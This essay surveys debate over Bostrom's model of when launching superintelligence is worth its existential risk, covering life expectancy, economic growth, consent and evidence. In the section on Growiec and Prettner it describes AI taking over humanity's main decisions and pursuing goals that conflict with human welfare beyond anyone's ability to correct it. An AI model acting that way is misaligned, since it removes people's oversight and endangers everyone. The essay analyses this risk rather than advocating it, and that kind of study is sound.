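Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. That result depends most on background danger, and estimates of it vary widely. People who care mainly about their own survival should accept a larger risk than humanity should, because they will die within decades anyway. Binder therefore worries that spreading safety techniques might sometimes increase existential risk. On the figures in the table, a technique that cut the risk from 25 to 15 per cent would give a selfish developer a reason to launch at once, even though humanity would do better to wait for decades.

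Even a little concern for future generations changes Bostrom's results. One reader proposed letting people sacrifice a tenth of their life expectancy to make the launch of superintelligence safer for those who come later. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, launching at the best time for present people gives them a life expectancy of about 910 years. If they give up a tenth of that, the launch can wait 19.6 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6 to 6.3 per cent.

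The same reader thought the model could postpone the launch forever. If it gives a wait of three years today, and people next year have the same life expectancy, it might give three years again. But the risk will have fallen by next year, so the remaining wait will be only two years. Bostrom describes a more plausible way for the delay to continue. The people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, and by the launch date a new group with the same preference could have replaced them.

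### Economic growth as the benefit

Economists have studied the same choice with higher income as the main benefit. Bostrom summarises *The AI Dilemma* (2024), in which Charles Jones considers a planner who wants to maximise total welfare. AI speeds up economic growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction, and the planner chooses how long to use it. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly additional income loses its value as people get richer. If AI also lowers death rates, the planner should accept a much higher total risk.

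A simpler calculation shows why the value of income matters so much. Suppose AI would make everyone permanently richer but might kill everyone at the start. Let a year of life at today's income be worth 6 units, and let *c* be the factor by which income rises. One possible value for a year of life is 6 + ln *c*, which grows without limit. Another is 7 − 1/*c*, which can never exceed 7. Both give the same value to a small raise today, but they allow very different risks:

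| Rise in income | Highest risk, unlimited value | Highest risk, limited value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 28% | 13% |
| 1,000 times | 54% | 14% |
| 1 million times | 70% | 14% |

If there is a limit to how much wealth can improve a year of life, no amount of wealth can justify a risk above one in seven. Longer life can justify a higher risk because it adds years instead of making each year richer. If AI raised income tenfold and also doubled life expectancy, the highest acceptable risk in the last column would rise from 13 to 57 per cent.

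Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious conclusion than Jones. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable job better than people, and they expect explosive growth only if it also takes over the main decisions from us, since slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. Catastrophe can follow in two ways. The AI's goals may conflict with human welfare from the start, or they may begin well but go wrong later, when nobody can correct them. The total probability is

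*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

where *p*₁ is the chance that such AI arrives, *p*₂ that it takes over, *p*₃ that its goals are wrong from the start, and *p*₄ that it can't be corrected later. If all four are 50 per cent, the total is about 19 per cent. Growiec and Prettner offer this only as an illustration and don't predict the true figure.

They find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, even if it was already low. If the risk can't be reduced to zero, the planner may prefer not to develop the AI at all. Only letting the value of income grow without limit overturns this result, and even then the planner would pay a lot for safety.

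The simpler calculation also helps explain how much people would pay to reduce the risk. Suppose AI has made people ten times richer, and they can remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction by permanently giving up some of their income. If there is a limit to how much income can benefit them, it is worth giving up as much as 41 per cent of it, because they lose little by becoming somewhat less rich, but if there is no limit, it is worth giving up only 8 per cent.

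The case for caution is also stronger if catastrophe can come after an AI's launch. Suppose the planner discounts the future at 1 per cent a year, life without AI would stay as it is, and the value of wealth has an upper limit. Even endless wealth then can't make up for an ongoing extinction risk above one in 600 a year, so an AI that seems safe at launch may still be a bad gamble. Growiec and Prettner think Jones misses this by treating the risk as one-off.

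### Consent and shares of the benefit

Häggström objects most strongly to Bostrom's decision to count only present people. He calls the passage setting aside future generations a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown any reckless policy others base on his figures. He fears that politicians and the heads of AI companies will take the results as advice.

In the online discussion, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may form part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can usefully study one part at a time. He added that voters and governments give little weight to people who might exist thousands of years from now. Critics answered that governments do plan for climate change and store nuclear waste for hundreds of years. Bostrom replied that they spend far less on such things than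 on the present population.

Bostrom seems right about government spending, but someone can care less about future people and still care whether any exist. The reader's calculation gives future generations only a tenth of present people's life expectancy, which is enough to double the wait. Bostrom also states that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, so readers who want to use it for policy have to add the considerations it leaves out.

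People alive today also care about what happens after they die. Häggström suspects that most people, if asked, would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He proposes that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Another critic noted that surgeons normally ask the patient before operating, whereas in Bostrom's model a planner decides.

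A launch exposes people to a new danger even if they refuse it, whereas a delay leaves them with the dangers they already face. Many people think this difference matters morally, even if those who will die during a delay haven't agreed to the delay either. A calculation of average life expectancy can't include the difference, because it counts a death from AI and a death from old age equally if they shorten life by the same number of years.

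The reader who suggested sacrificing a tenth of life expectancy made this point using a footnote in which Bostrom lets the risk represent the expected share of people who die. Under the go/no-go rule, a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is therefore as good as killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the second plan monstrous, yet it is better than the first for anyone who cares about humanity's survival, because the remaining 3 per cent could have children.

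Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the results are the same. He added that some people object to such unequal outcomes. These distinctions are fair, but they are further reasons not to judge a launch by life expectancy alone.

Self-interested people would also disagree about the best launch date. With an initial risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, someone with 10 years left to live would want to wait about 4 months, and someone with 60 years left nearly 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off generally favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

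That argument assumes that they would receive the treatments, but some readers doubted that everyone would. If a safe launch gave 1,400 years of life to 1 per cent of people and nothing to the rest, average life expectancy would still rise at any risk below 25 per cent, the same limit as for a 1 per cent chance that everyone benefits. But the other 99 per cent, probably including the poor, would face the danger without benefiting.

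Other readers pointed out that AI might make life worse than death, for instance if a few people used it to control everyone else permanently. The medical advances that would make a good future so valuable could also prolong people's suffering. If there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years in misery, with each year as bad as an ordinary year is good, the highest extinction risk worth taking falls from 97 to 77 per cent.

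### Evidence and assumptions

Some of Bostrom's figures come from good data. Statisticians know how long people live now and how rarely healthy twenty-year-olds die, and health economists have studied how people value extra years of life. But no data show how dangerous superintelligence would be, how quickly research would make it safer, or whether it could stop ageing.

Even well-supported figures can give misleading results in the model. A life expectancy of 40 years with a constant death rate means that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, or about 208 million of the 8.3 billion now alive. In reality, 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75 per cent. The model has the right average lifespan but makes too many people die early, so it overstates the deaths during a short delay. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait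 is 9 years in the model but 20 years with the death rate held at 0.75 per cent. On Bostrom's other assumptions, the right answer is probably in between, because people now alive will die at higher rates as they get older.

The benefits of superintelligence also depend on what medicine can do without it. Bostrom calculates that the best pause would lengthen if death rates fell before the launch, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is. Readers saw this as a serious omission, and some suggested that people could pursue longer lives through ordinary research or less powerful AI. Bostrom agreed that such progress would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile. If medicine would give people 200 years without superintelligence, the highest risk worth taking under the go/no-go rule would fall from 97 to 86 per cent without discounting, and from 44 to 12 per cent with a 3 per cent discount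 rate.

The size of the benefit largely determines the go/no-go result, but in the timing model, increasing an already large benefit changes little. If risk falls by 10 per cent a year, assuming an endless life raises the best risk at launch only from 18.6 to 19.2 per cent, because people who wait can still get most of the same reward later. An advocate of launching now therefore has to argue that safety research is slow or that the risk is already low, rather than just assume an even longer life.

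The best wait before launch is longer when the expected benefit is smaller. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and superintelligence would extend life expectancy only to 60 years, the best wait is 19.5 years instead of 9.4. If a safe launch had a 1 per cent chance of bringing the 1,400-year lifespan, the wait would be 22 years. We can't infer from present death rates how likely superintelligence is to stop ageing, so the case for the shorter wait depends on confidence in a treatment that nobody has invented yet.
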